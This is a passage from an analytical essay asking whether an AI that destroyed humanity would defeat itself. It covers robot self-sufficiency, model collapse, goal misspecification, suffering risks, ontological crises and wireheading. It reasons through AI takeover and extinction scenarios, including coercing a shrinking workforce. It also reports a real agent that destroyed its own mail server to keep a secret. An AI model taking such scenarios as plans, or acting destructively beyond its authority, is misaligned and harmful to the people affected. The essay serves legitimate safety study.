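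Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. The robots aren't very useful yet, and she thinks their "brains" are a bigger problem than their bodies. If so, better AI could suddenly make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that nobody has built the sensors needed to record what a human hand feels. She also gave a common reply, that robots could use different senses, much as self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lasers.

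*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers some evidence for Cotra's view. It describes a surgical robot that can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside. A person controls the robot, so the hardware is already capable of delicate movement, and what is missing is a way to control it without a person. But the paper names cost as the other main barrier, and a surgical robot is a poor guide to what a cheap machine could do in a mine.

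A robot's durability may matter more than its dexterity. Lee compares a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days. A fleet of 100 million robots that each broke down once a week would need 5.2 billion repairs a year.

The rate of growth also matters a lot. Suppose that companies make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, a figure Cotra used in the debate, that production doubles every year, and that the robots never wear out. The total passes 100 million in the 14th year. If production triples every year instead, the total passes 100 million in the tenth. Neither rate is a forecast, but a modest disagreement about growth could account for several years of the difference between Cotra and Lee.

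People would have to help build the first good general-purpose robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI systems will design the robots and manage the human workers who make them. Once robots can build factories that make more robots, growth would depend much less on human labour.

Cotra also thinks that AI might skip most of this, because superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in a laboratory to produce tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. He points out that we can build aeroplanes that outperform birds in some ways, but are nowhere near building an actual bird that can land on a branch. Building a hand that heals after a cut, he suggests, may be a similar problem.

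### Knowledge in people's heads

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this knowledge isn't written down.

Cotra gives two answers. First, companies would profit from automating these jobs, so they would train AI systems on this knowledge. Second, a generally competent AI could learn as people do, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error. The second answer depends on how much time the AI has. It could survive decades of trial and error if it had a secure power supply and plenty of spare chips, but not if it had neither.

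The two also disagreed about the incentive to automate. Lee suspected that chip makers had already automated most routine work and still employed people because someone has to fix a machine when it fails at night. Collier pointed out that attempts to make more chips in the United States repeatedly run into a shortage of trained workers, and Cotra expected demand for AI chips to create strong pressure to build more factories. Collier also doubted that every supplier of some obscure component would have this incentive. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots wouldn't need separate training for each job.

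### How many people would it need?

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Even 40 million would be about one person in 200, and that total would have to include the people who feed and house the other workers. So an AI's need for upkeep would protect only a small minority of people.

The number of people an AI would need should fall as automation spreads. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work with only thousands of people helping. Lee thinks it would still take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the last 1% of a job often needs a person and the jobs are so spread out. If a mine in Chile has a task that robots can't do, somebody has to be at that mine.

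These people might not need much expertise, since they could wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI told them. Lee thinks this arrangement could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people completely, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it might find enough it can coerce or enough willing defectors.

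Both would change their minds if robots developed faster or slower than they expected, but they would look for somewhat different signs:

| What to watch | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Wants to see them improving, and to know whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million | Thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps using machines with bigger knobs |
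| Humanoid robots | Wants to track how many companies make each year | A rapid rise, with lower costs and easier repairs, would be a sign that he was wrong |
| Specialised robots | Count as progress if they take over more of the work of making chips and power | If they improve while humanoids remain rare, people will probably stay essential |

Cotra would also expect AI to take longer to become self-sufficient through robots if general-purpose robot software made no progress in the next couple of years. She would like someone to map the whole process of making and powering AI, count the people it needs, and track that number over time.

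### An AI that attacks too soon

A planner that knew it needed people would normally wait until it had a substitute for them. A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* argued that an AI able to kill everyone at once must already be able to do without people, since anything that competent would be unlikely to overlook such an obvious problem. The reader wasn't certain, though, because existing AI systems can outperform people at narrow tasks and still fail in ways very unlike human failures.

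A less capable system might well overlook its dependence on people. Another reader imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody had told to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences, and seizes a large share of the world's computing, communications and power, with dire results. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to contact the right people, but nobody is there to answer and the phones don't work.

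This is a clear case of self-defeat if the AI wanted to keep going. The reader thought that a system able to cause great harm, but not to protect its own interests, might appear sooner than one that could do both. A superintelligence is less likely to make this mistake.

If an AI needs people to keep it running, whether that saves anyone depends on how it kills them. If it has to hunt people down with drones, it may lose its power supply before it finishes, and people in remote places might survive. But a disease keeps spreading after the AI that released it has stopped working, so an AI could lose its last data centre a month after the attack and still kill nearly everyone.

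The AI's need for people protects them much better before an attack, when it can deter the AI, than after one. But it deters only an AI that knows an attack would endanger it and cares about that. An AI that wrongly believes its robots can take over people's work won't be deterred, and one that doesn't mind being destroyed may attack even though it knows the power will fail.

### Does a machine civilisation need a living planet?

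James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that living things help keep the Earth habitable, argued in *Novacene* (2019) that intelligent machines would need the Earth to stay cool just as we do, and so would want to preserve the living system that cools it. The sun is slowly getting hotter, and plants and microbes help counteract this by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

Even if he was right, the machines would need forests and plankton more than they needed us. The sun brightens by only about 1% in 100 million years, which leaves plenty of time to find a substitute for them. Machines might remove the carbon dioxide themselves, put a sunshade in space, or leave Earth.

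A growing machine industry would also heat the Earth. People use about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI started at 20 terawatts, got its power from nuclear plants and doubled its use every year, it would release heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight after six years and all of it after 13. Plants can remove carbon dioxide from the air, but they couldn't remove that much heat from the planet. The AI would have to limit its growth or move some of its industry into space, whether or not anything was still alive on Earth.

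### Learning from its own output

An AI that could maintain itself might still need people to learn from. Today's language models first learn from human writing, but models now write a growing amount of the text on the internet. If each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, the models can gradually lose accuracy and variety, which researchers call model collapse.

Suppose 1% of the texts in a collection mention a rare bird. A model learns from them and writes 100 new texts, and its successor learns only from those. Even if each new text has the correct 1% chance of mentioning the bird, there is a 37% chance that none of them does (0.99^100). In that case, neither the successor nor any later model trained the same way can learn that the bird exists. Rare subjects tend to disappear first because common ones are much less likely to be left out by chance.

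Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that language models can get worse when each is trained on the previous one's output. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in every generation.

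Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a more complete remedy in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), which was to keep all the original data and add each generation's output to it. They proved that this works in a simple statistical model, linear regression. If new data replace the old each time, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error after one. If the data accumulate, the error can't exceed the first generation's multiplied by

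1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6

which is about 1.64, however many generations follow. Experiments with language models and with models that generate images and molecules also avoided collapse when the data accumulated.

An AI could guard against model collapse by copying the world's libraries before it killed humanity. It might not need to, because collapse happens when people or an AI train new models, and a finished model doesn't get worse just by running.

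Some systems already learn a great deal without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model set itself programming problems and learn from its attempts to solve them, using a computer to check the answers. That model had already learned from human writing, so it still depended on people, but the work shows that a system can keep improving without new human examples.

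This kind of training works when something other than a person can check the answer. A chess program can detect that it has won, and a robot can detect that a bridge has collapsed. An AI might need people to tell it whether a joke would make them laugh, but it would have no use for the answer after killing them unless its final goal was about people.

### Would people still be useful?

A superintelligence that could manage without people might still benefit from their help, but their involvement could also make its results worse. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of this second possibility on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In chess, a person working with an AI plays better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. Doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's often do worse at diagnosis than the AI alone. These are narrow tasks, and doctors might learn to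 use the AI's advice better, but the examples show that people can hinder an AI even in fields they know well.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue, plausibly, that designed minds could give more diverse advice than people, who all share the same evolutionary history. They add that such minds would use much less energy, but this isn't true of much existing hardware. A single high-end AI chip uses several times the roughly 100 watts that a human body runs on, and people are also good at fiddly repairs. But that 100 watts leaves out the energy needed for farming, housing and twenty years of growing up, and a superintelligence would presumably improve on today's chips.

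A more general argument for keeping people comes from economics. Yudkowsky discusses it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, using two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each wants 30 of both and they don't trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country still ends up with 30 of both, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so trade saves both of them labour even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

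This result, David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, suggests that a superintelligence could gain by trading with people even if it outperformed them at every task. But the calculation assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist and keep its land. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, and it might save far more by seizing Sylvania and putting Freedonian workers there. Yudkowsky also points out that a rich man will pay a high price for something he wants only if he can't get it more cheaply from anyone else. People selling their labor to an AI that could build its own workers would face the same problem.

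### Would a curious AI keep people?

Elon Musk has suggested that a maximally curious AI would be safe because it would find humanity more interesting than a world without it. This assumes that a curious AI would be interested mainly in things like us. The LessWrong essay *Maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that curiosity always involves preferring some truths to others. A child who loves dinosaurs may be bored by history homework. An AI could be just as fascinated by prime numbers or the insides of stars, and it might take the Earth apart to build a better telescope.

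A superintelligence might not feel curious. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could instead decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, which is how much better its decisions would be if it knew something. It could even investigate things with no particular goal in mind, having noticed that doing so is sometimes useful.

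Suppose an AI wants to clear a forest for solar panels, which would be worth 5 units to it. It thinks there is a 1% chance that some organism in the forest uses a chemical process worth 1,000 units, and finding out would use resources worth 1 unit. If it clears the forest at once, it gets 5. If it studies the forest first and then clears it, it can expect 5 + 10 − 1 = 14. So it has good reason to do the research even if it feels no curiosity, but the research only delays the destruction.

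Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about novelty, using the example of an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe. When further experiments stopped being worthwhile, it would make the best one forever. The AI wouldn't be making a mistake, even though people would call this boring. An AI that needed living things only to learn from could likewise reach a point where studying them further wasn't worthwhile.

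The best argument for keeping some people and other species alive is that an AI can't know in advance what it will want to ask. A recording of a conversation doesn't reveal how the speaker would have answered a different question, and a genome doesn't record everything an animal learned from its parents. Some people also argue that an AI would want to study its own origins for clues about any aliens it might meet. Since extinction is hard to reverse, a cautious AI might keep some people and other species alive in case it needed them.

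An AI that learned by watching people wouldn't need eight billion of them, or have any reason to make the ones it kept happy. It might also learn less from each further year of watching. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that cared about history could preserve our brains or keep a digital record of how our atoms were arranged, and might occasionally run a simulated person from these records. They think that if an AI did find something like humans more fascinating than anything else, the result would probably be horrible for the humans.

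## Goals about living beings, and whether purpose needs life

An AI that keeps people only to answer its questions can get rid of them when it has no more questions. An AI whose final goal is about people can't replace them so easily, because a substitute would have to satisfy the goal itself. The self-defeat argument is therefore strongest for goals of this kind, but whether extinction would make such a goal fail depends on exactly what the AI counts as success.

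### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for achieving a goal in a way that fits its wording but violates the programmers' intentions. In one of his examples, they tell an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes, but it paralyses everyone's face in a permanent grin because that is more efficient. John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, goes through Bostrom's attempts to repair the goal. If the programmers forbid the AI to interfere directly with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it can put electrodes in their pleasure centres.

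*Superintelligence 12*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives his answer to the common objection that a superintelligence would know what its programmers meant. He agrees that it would know, but if its goal is to make people smile, it will pursue that goal rather than what the programmers meant. Stories about genies make a similar point about careless wishes, but a member of the group observed that fictional genies often twist a wish on purpose, whereas this AI has no desire to be contrary.

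These examples assume that somebody writes the goal down and that the AI takes it literally. According to Danaher, the critic Richard Loosemore thinks this describes only one style of AI, which developers needn't follow. Today's language models get their tendencies from training and are often good at working out what people mean. But training can produce a goal that differs from the intended one, as with the barn painter that came to prefer smooth arm movements. So the "wording" of a goal here means whatever test of success the system applies, even if nobody wrote it down.

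### Four goals

Here is what extinction would do to four goals, and how many people the AI would have reason to keep.

| Goal | Effect of human extinction | Possible substitutes | People the AI would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise smiles | No more human smiles | Artificial faces | Anywhere from none to as many as possible |
| Maximise approval | No more human approval | AI systems that approve | At least one, unless AI approval counts |
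| Cause suffering | No more human suffering | Animals or artificial minds that can suffer | As many as possible, unless other victims are cheaper |
| Prevent human deaths | No more human deaths | None needed | None, unless it can stop people from dying |

What the smile maximiser would do depends on whether it counts the total number of smiles or the share of people who are smiling. If it counts the total, it has reason to keep as many people as it can and make them all smile constantly. If it counts the share, one person who always smiles scores 100%, so it could kill everybody else. If it killed that person too, the share would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If artificial faces count, it could meet its goal without any people.

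An AI that maximises approval needs someone to approve of it. Suppose its score is the number of people who approve of it minus the number who disapprove. If three billion approve and five billion disapprove, the score is minus two billion. Killing everyone would raise the score to zero, but killing only the critics would raise it to three billion. So extinction is never the AI's best option if at least one person approves, or if the AI can make someone approve. It might use drugs or threats to do so, unless approval counts only when people are free to refuse it. That condition would protect some of people's freedom as well as their lives, but it would make the goal much harder to specify.

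An AI that wanted people to suffer would need them alive. Hardly anyone would build such an AI deliberately, but *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes how it might happen by accident. Suppose an AI contains an accurate representation of what people value, V, and tries to maximise it. A small error that changed V to −V would make it pursue whatever people least want.

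Sotala and Gloor also cite Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" as a fictional example of keeping victims alive to torture them. A computer called AM has killed everyone except five people, whom it has tormented for 109 years. When four of them die in a mercy killing, AM can't bring them back, so it changes the survivor's body to stop him from killing himself. If AM wanted to cause as much suffering as possible, it defeated itself when it killed billions of potential victims. But AM kept running, and its self-defeat didn't help the survivor.

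An AI with the goal of preventing deaths could minimise them by ensuring that nobody else is born, even though this goal sounds like the kindest of the four. Suppose the population would otherwise stay at eight billion and everyone would live to 80. Then 100 million people would die each year, or 100 billion over 1,000 years. If the AI killed everyone today, there would be only eight billion deaths. Sterilising everyone and letting them live out their lives would give the same total. If the AI gave later deaths even slightly less weight, it would prefer sterilisation, and humanity would die out without the AI killing anyone.

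If the AI could stop people from dying, it would do better to keep them alive. But it might still prevent births, since every new person is someone who could die. It might also keep people unconscious in a vault, where they would have fewer accidents.

Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* gives a similar example from film, the robot Ultron, who wants to save the world by eradicating humanity. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a much smaller, real case. An AI agent was trying to keep a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. Instead of asking that person to change their password, it destroyed its own mail server, apparently without realising that its owner would lose the use of it too. A goal of preventing something can be satisfied by destroying whatever it might happen to, whether that is a mail server or a population. Unlike this agent, which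 made its mistake through poor understanding, the imagined superintelligence would fully understand what it was doing.

### Kept alive, but not treated well

When a goal does require living people, the AI has reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily to treat them well. People keep farm animals in great numbers because they want to eat them, and this dependence hasn't done much for the animals' welfare. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and note that factory farms maltreat large numbers of animals to maximise production.

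Sotala and Gloor argue that some futures would be worse than extinction. They define a suffering risk as one that would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. In a simplified calculation, they score a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. If an AI kept ten people alive and seven of them were mostly unhappy, the total would be −4, which is lower than the 0 for a world without people.

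Not everyone would accept this calculation, and it ignores the wrong of killing people who want to live. But the idea that life can be worse than death is familiar. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom considered some conditions worse than death, including relying on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed. They acknowledge that the patients were predicting how they would feel in those conditions, but add that some people with serious conditions choose euthanasia where it is legal.

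They also discuss West's more hopeful argument that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells becomes cheaper than farming animals, people may stop farming them, just as machines reduced the demand for slaves. This is a good reason to hope that substitutes will reduce suffering when those who cause it only want what their victims supply. But it is much less reassuring for people whose survival depends on being useful to an AI, since a substitute might also end the AI's reason for keeping them alive. And if the AI's goal is suffering itself, any substitute would have to be another being that can suffer.

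A nearly right goal could be more dangerous for people than a completely alien one. An AI that only wanted paperclips would have no reason to keep anyone alive once it no longer needed their help. An AI whose goals were mostly good might fill the universe with people but get something important wrong about how they should live. Sotala and Gloor give the example of some people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to such values might preserve people and let them suffer needlessly.

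One proposed precaution, which Sotala and Gloor attribute to Yudkowsky, is not to give an AI a complete representation of human values. Then a change of sign in its goals wouldn't direct it to exactly what people would find worst. This might prevent some terrible outcomes, but an AI that knew less about what people value might be worse at protecting them. Sotala and Gloor give reasons to think several kinds of suffering risk are plausible, but their examples don't show how likely an AI is to end up with any particular goal.

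### When the AI's picture of the world changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI has a settled idea of what a person is, but an AI might learn something that makes its original goal hard to interpret. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the agent's model of what things exist and how they behave.

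His example is an AI that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not represent atoms as clearly defined objects, or at all, so it needs another way to tell whether it has achieved its goal. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *ontological crisis* gives the human example of a religious believer who loses faith in God and has to work out what to live for.

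De Blanc proposed a way to translate the goal. Suppose U gives a score to each state in the old model. The agent constructs a function φ that matches each state *x* in the new model with one or more states in the old one, and gives each match a probability. The new score is then the average old score of the matching states:

new score of *x* = sum over old states *y* of (probability that *x* matches *y*) × U(*y*)

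To find good matches, the agent also needs a translation in the other direction. It should be able to translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back without losing much accuracy. The two models should also predict similar readings from the agent's sensors. De Blanc's program searches for the pair of translations that makes these predictions agree most closely.

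He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The program matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

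A goal about people could change more drastically. Suppose an AI gets one point for each person and then learns how to make computer copies of their minds. Its translation of the goal gives a copy a 10% chance of being a person. If the resources that support one human body could run 100 copies, using them for copies would score an expected 10 points instead of 1. The AI would therefore replace people with copies even though it thought the copies probably weren't people. It would prefer the human only if it gave a copy less than a 1% chance of being a person.

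De Blanc's method could make the replacement even easier, because it matches states by how they behave and ignores their labels. If a copy looked like a person to the AI's sensors and reacted as a person would to everything the AI did, the method would treat the two alike, whether or not the copy felt anything. Replacing people with such copies would kill them, but it wouldn't defeat the AI's goal as the AI now understood it.

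An ontological crisis might also come too late to save anyone. An AI could kill everyone and keep copies of them, then conclude from further research that the copies weren't people. It would then have defeated itself by its new standard.

Philosophers don't agree on what people are either. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks what "us" refers to in the claim that AI may kill us all, and why it couldn't include superintelligent AI systems. If an AI's goal was to ensure that "we" survive, and it counted itself as one of us, it could meet that goal by being the only survivor.

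An AI might not have such a crisis if it could fit whatever it learned into its original model, because its goal would still apply. De Blanc also discusses defining the goal by the agent's own sensory input, which doesn't change when its theory of the world does. He finds this unsatisfactory because people usually care about the world rather than a signal, which the agent might manipulate. An AI with a goal defined by its sensory input wouldn't need living beings to achieve it.

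He warns that his method is ad hoc and too slow for large models, so it isn't a forecast of what a superintelligence would do. According to LessWrong, an AI in an ontological crisis might keep pursuing its old goals dangerously, or it might lose all ability to understand the world and become harmless. People would be safe if the crisis made the AI harmless before it attacked, but there is no particular reason to expect that timing.

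### Would a wise AI value people?

Some people expect a superintelligence's goals to improve as it learns more. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum essay, argues that any AI capable of repeatedly improving itself would come to recognise objective value and so preserve humanity. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. To improve itself, an AI must be able to tell better from worse.
2. The same ability to recognise patterns works in mathematics, beauty and ethics.
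3. So a superintelligence would recognise the value of people and of the complex life that evolution has produced.
4. It couldn't keep a goal that contradicted the value it recognised.
5. So it would preserve people and the biosphere.

If this is right, the AI doesn't defeat itself, because it never destroys life. But the essay's evidence for line 2 is weak. One example is that different systems arrive at hexagons when they need to divide a surface efficiently. This shows that hexagons are good for dividing surfaces, not that there is an objective reason to divide them. A planner could recognise the most efficient way to build a prison without thinking that anyone should be in it. Another example is that language models recognise which animals people find adorable, but the models learned from human writing, so this isn't independent evidence that every intelligence would care about those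 animals.

Line 4 conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, describes as a more formal version of the claim, associated with the philosopher David Hume, that values and rationality are independent. An AI might understand that people value their lives without valuing those lives itself, just as it could understand what its programmers meant and still pursue smiles.

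The first superintelligence might learn to care about people, either from its training or from later reflection, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't rule this out. But *The Superwisdom Thesis* says that every self-improving AI must come to care about them, and one possible exception would refute that.

Even an AI that valued complexity might not preserve people. According to the essay, turning the biosphere into computers would destroy objective value by replacing complexity with uniformity. But a superintelligence might be able to replace the biosphere with something more complex. To protect people, it would have to value them in particular, or think that nothing else could replace what was valuable about them.

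### Do purposes need a living thing?

A deeper argument is that machines can't have purposes of their own because they aren't alive. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a living thing has something at stake because, unlike a stone, it must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to continue existing. Some things are therefore good for it and others bad. Francisco Varela, a biologist, and Evan Thompson, a philosopher, developed similar ideas. Sugar, for example, is food only if there is an organism, such as a bacterium, that can live on it.

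Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies this view to AI. He says that organisms are autopoietic, meaning they make and maintain themselves. A cell's metabolism produces the molecules for its membrane and its internal machinery. The membrane controls what goes in and out, which keeps conditions inside the cell suitable for those molecules to work and the metabolism to continue. Jaeger thinks that an organism's primary goal is to keep this process going, and that nobody had to give it that goal.

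People supply an algorithm with its instructions, data and computer. It may have some freedom to choose among tasks, but Jaeger thinks its goals ultimately come from outside, so it can act only for someone else. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise contrasts people's biological needs with the "needs" of AI agents, which developers define.

Applied to a superintelligence that has killed everyone, the argument would be:

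1. Only a living thing has purposes of its own.
2. The superintelligence isn't alive, so it can only serve the purposes of living things.
3. It has killed all the living things whose purposes it could serve.
4. So it has no purposes left.

Even if all of this is true, the machine could keep running. A robot lawnmower that recharges itself will still cut the grass the week after its owner dies. Jaeger could say that it is now serving a dead person's purpose, or no purpose, but that wouldn't change what the lawnmower does.

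Functionalists reply that a goal is defined by the part it plays in guiding behaviour, not by what the system is made of. On this view, a machine has the goal of making paperclips if it represents a future full of paperclips, compares plans by how many paperclips they would produce, and changes its plan when something gets in the way. It doesn't matter that someone else gave it the goal or that it isn't alive, so it would still have its purpose if all life went extinct.

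Jaeger would reply that the machine is only imitating having a goal. He may be right, and perhaps nothing matters to the machine in the way that food matters to a bacterium. But a machine that perfectly imitates an agent that wants people's atoms would do what that agent would do, so it would be just as dangerous.

His view also makes it harder to call the machine self-defeating. If it never had a final goal of its own, it had none to defeat, and the purposes that failed were those of the people who gave them to it.

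*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws a more reassuring conclusion from a similar theory. It argues that because AI has no drive to maintain itself, it doesn't value survival or growth at the expense of others. This may be a good reason not to expect an AI to fear death as animals do, but it doesn't rebut the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't rely on that drive.

Jaeger also thinks algorithms can't deal with badly defined problems or set their own goals, and he calls artificial superintelligence "an unrealistic myth". If he is right, nobody needs to worry about what a superintelligence would do after killing everyone, because it couldn't exist. But this doesn't show that a superintelligence would defeat itself.

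Applying Jaeger's theory to a self-sufficient AI also raises a problem. The AI's robots would build factories, the factories would make chips and more robots, and the chips would run the AI that directed the robots. This looks a bit like a cell, in which every part helps to produce the others. Jaeger says that living matter differs from other matter in how it is organised, not in what it contains. An AI that could manage without people might therefore be closer than today's systems to having purposes of its own.

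Jaeger replies that a cell's "software" and "hardware" continually produce each other, while computers keep the two separate, even when a program is put into a robot. But it isn't obvious why the separation should matter if the whole system can rebuild itself. If it doesn't matter, the machines would count as living things and could support the purposes that need life. If it does, the machines have no purposes of their own but can still keep building.

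### Bostrom's uninhabited society

Bostrom describes a future society with a booming economy and far more advanced technology than ours, but with no one who is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He compares it to a Disneyland without children, because nobody is there to benefit from it.

This society could be a complete success by the standards of the systems that run it. If their goal is to build computers, they can succeed without anyone enjoying the computers. They fail if their goal is to make people happy, though the economy might keep growing in either case. So a world full of machines that pursue goals very effectively can still be pointless, in the sense that nothing in it matters to anyone.

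*Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of views on human extinction, asks what would be bad about such a society, and for whom. One possible answer is that happy people could have existed there instead. Someone who thinks things can be bad only for particular individuals may reject this answer, but could still object to the AI killing the people who were alive before. The answer doesn't affect whether the society's machines keep running.

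It is also hard to know whether a society of machines would contain conscious beings. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence might build worker robots or programs that could feel pain, if pain was the most efficient way to control them. It might also create conscious simulations of people for research. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". An AI could therefore wipe out biological life and still create a vast number of beings who suffer.

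*Unpicking Extinction* also reports a claim by supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that favours rapid technological progress. They say we needn't worry about "zombie" intelligence, which would have no conscious experience, because conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage. If so, the empty society might eventually lose to a conscious one. But the survey finds little support for the theory behind this claim, and the advantage would matter only if there were competition. An unconscious singleton that had already eliminated its rivals would have no conscious competitor to lose to. Even if conscious machines did win, they might be nothing like the people whom the first machines had killed.

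## Whether the system would last after the destruction

Suppose a superintelligence has killed every living thing, its robots can keep its machines running, and its goal doesn't require anyone to be alive. It no longer needs what it destroyed, but it could still fail by tampering with its own goal and then doing nothing, or by splitting into factions.

### A puzzle with a shortcut

A system is wireheading when it tampers with its own measure of success instead of achieving what that measure is supposed to track. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that every superintelligence that people design will end up doing this:

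1. A designed AI tries to get the highest score from a utility function that its designers chose.
2. That function, or at least the AI's means of reading it, is part of the AI's own program.
3. A superintelligence can, by definition, defeat any protection that people put around the function.
4. Rewriting the function so that it always gives a score of infinity is the best possible move, since nothing can score higher.
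5. So the AI eventually rewrites it, and then has no reason to do anything else.

His example is a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle, with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. After *n* moves, it scores 100 − *n* if the tiles are in order and −*n* if they aren't. The tiles start two moves from being in order, so the best score it can get by solving the puzzle is 98. But if the program can also rewrite its utility function, it can give itself an infinite score however the tiles are arranged. It does so and stops, leaving the tiles out of order.

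Menezes exempts systems that evolve. Hunger, pain and loneliness guide people's behaviour, and natural selection removes versions of these feelings that don't lead to survival and reproduction. An evolved superintelligence would be under the same pressure to persist. He adds that a designed AI might start an evolutionary process before it learned to rewrite its own function. The better its designers protect the function, the more time the AI has to start one, so he concludes that protecting the function makes the AI more dangerous.

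Even if he is right, the AI may become idle too late to help anyone. He says that the usual dangers apply while an AI is more intelligent than people but can't yet defeat the protection. The AI could kill everybody in that period.

### Which function does the scoring?

Line 4 is the weak point because it compares a score from the original function with a score from its replacement. The program has to decide while it still has the original. Under that function, solving the puzzle scores 98, while rewriting the function and leaving the tiles alone scores less than zero if the rewrite counts as a move. So the program should solve the puzzle.

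*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent never chooses to modify its utility function if it judges possible changes to itself by looking ahead and makes only those that strictly increase the value it expects. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had reached a similar conclusion about a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function.

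The proof depends on how the agent makes its decisions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares agents that can change how they choose actions with agents that can change their utility functions. The consequences are mostly similar, but some pitfalls arise only for the second kind.

An agent would also have reason to tamper if its final goal was the measure itself. A paperclip maker that wants a high number on its paperclip counter, rather than paperclips, would serve its current goal by hacking the counter. Training could produce a goal like this, since developers train many systems with a numerical reward.

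But an AI that had hacked its counter wouldn't necessarily become idle. The program in the puzzle stops because nothing can improve on infinity. Suppose the counter could give at most one point per second, and the AI wanted as many points as possible. Each extra day of electricity would then be worth 86,400 points, so the AI would have reason to build power stations, guard them, and get rid of anyone who might switch the counter off.

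### Keeping a goal for a very long time

An AI that never chose to change its goal might still lose it through errors in computer memory. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution run by advanced AI could protect against this by keeping copies of all the information, resources and AI systems it needed in many places on Earth, and later on other planets. Only a global disaster could then stop the institution from rebuilding.

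Copies also let the AI correct small errors. Suppose a description of the AI's goal is a billion bits long, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about 1,000 errors every year. Suppose instead that the AI keeps five copies, compares them once a year, and sets each bit to the value most of them have. An error gets through only if the same bit flips in at least three copies in the same year. If the errors are independent, that should happen about once in 100 million years.

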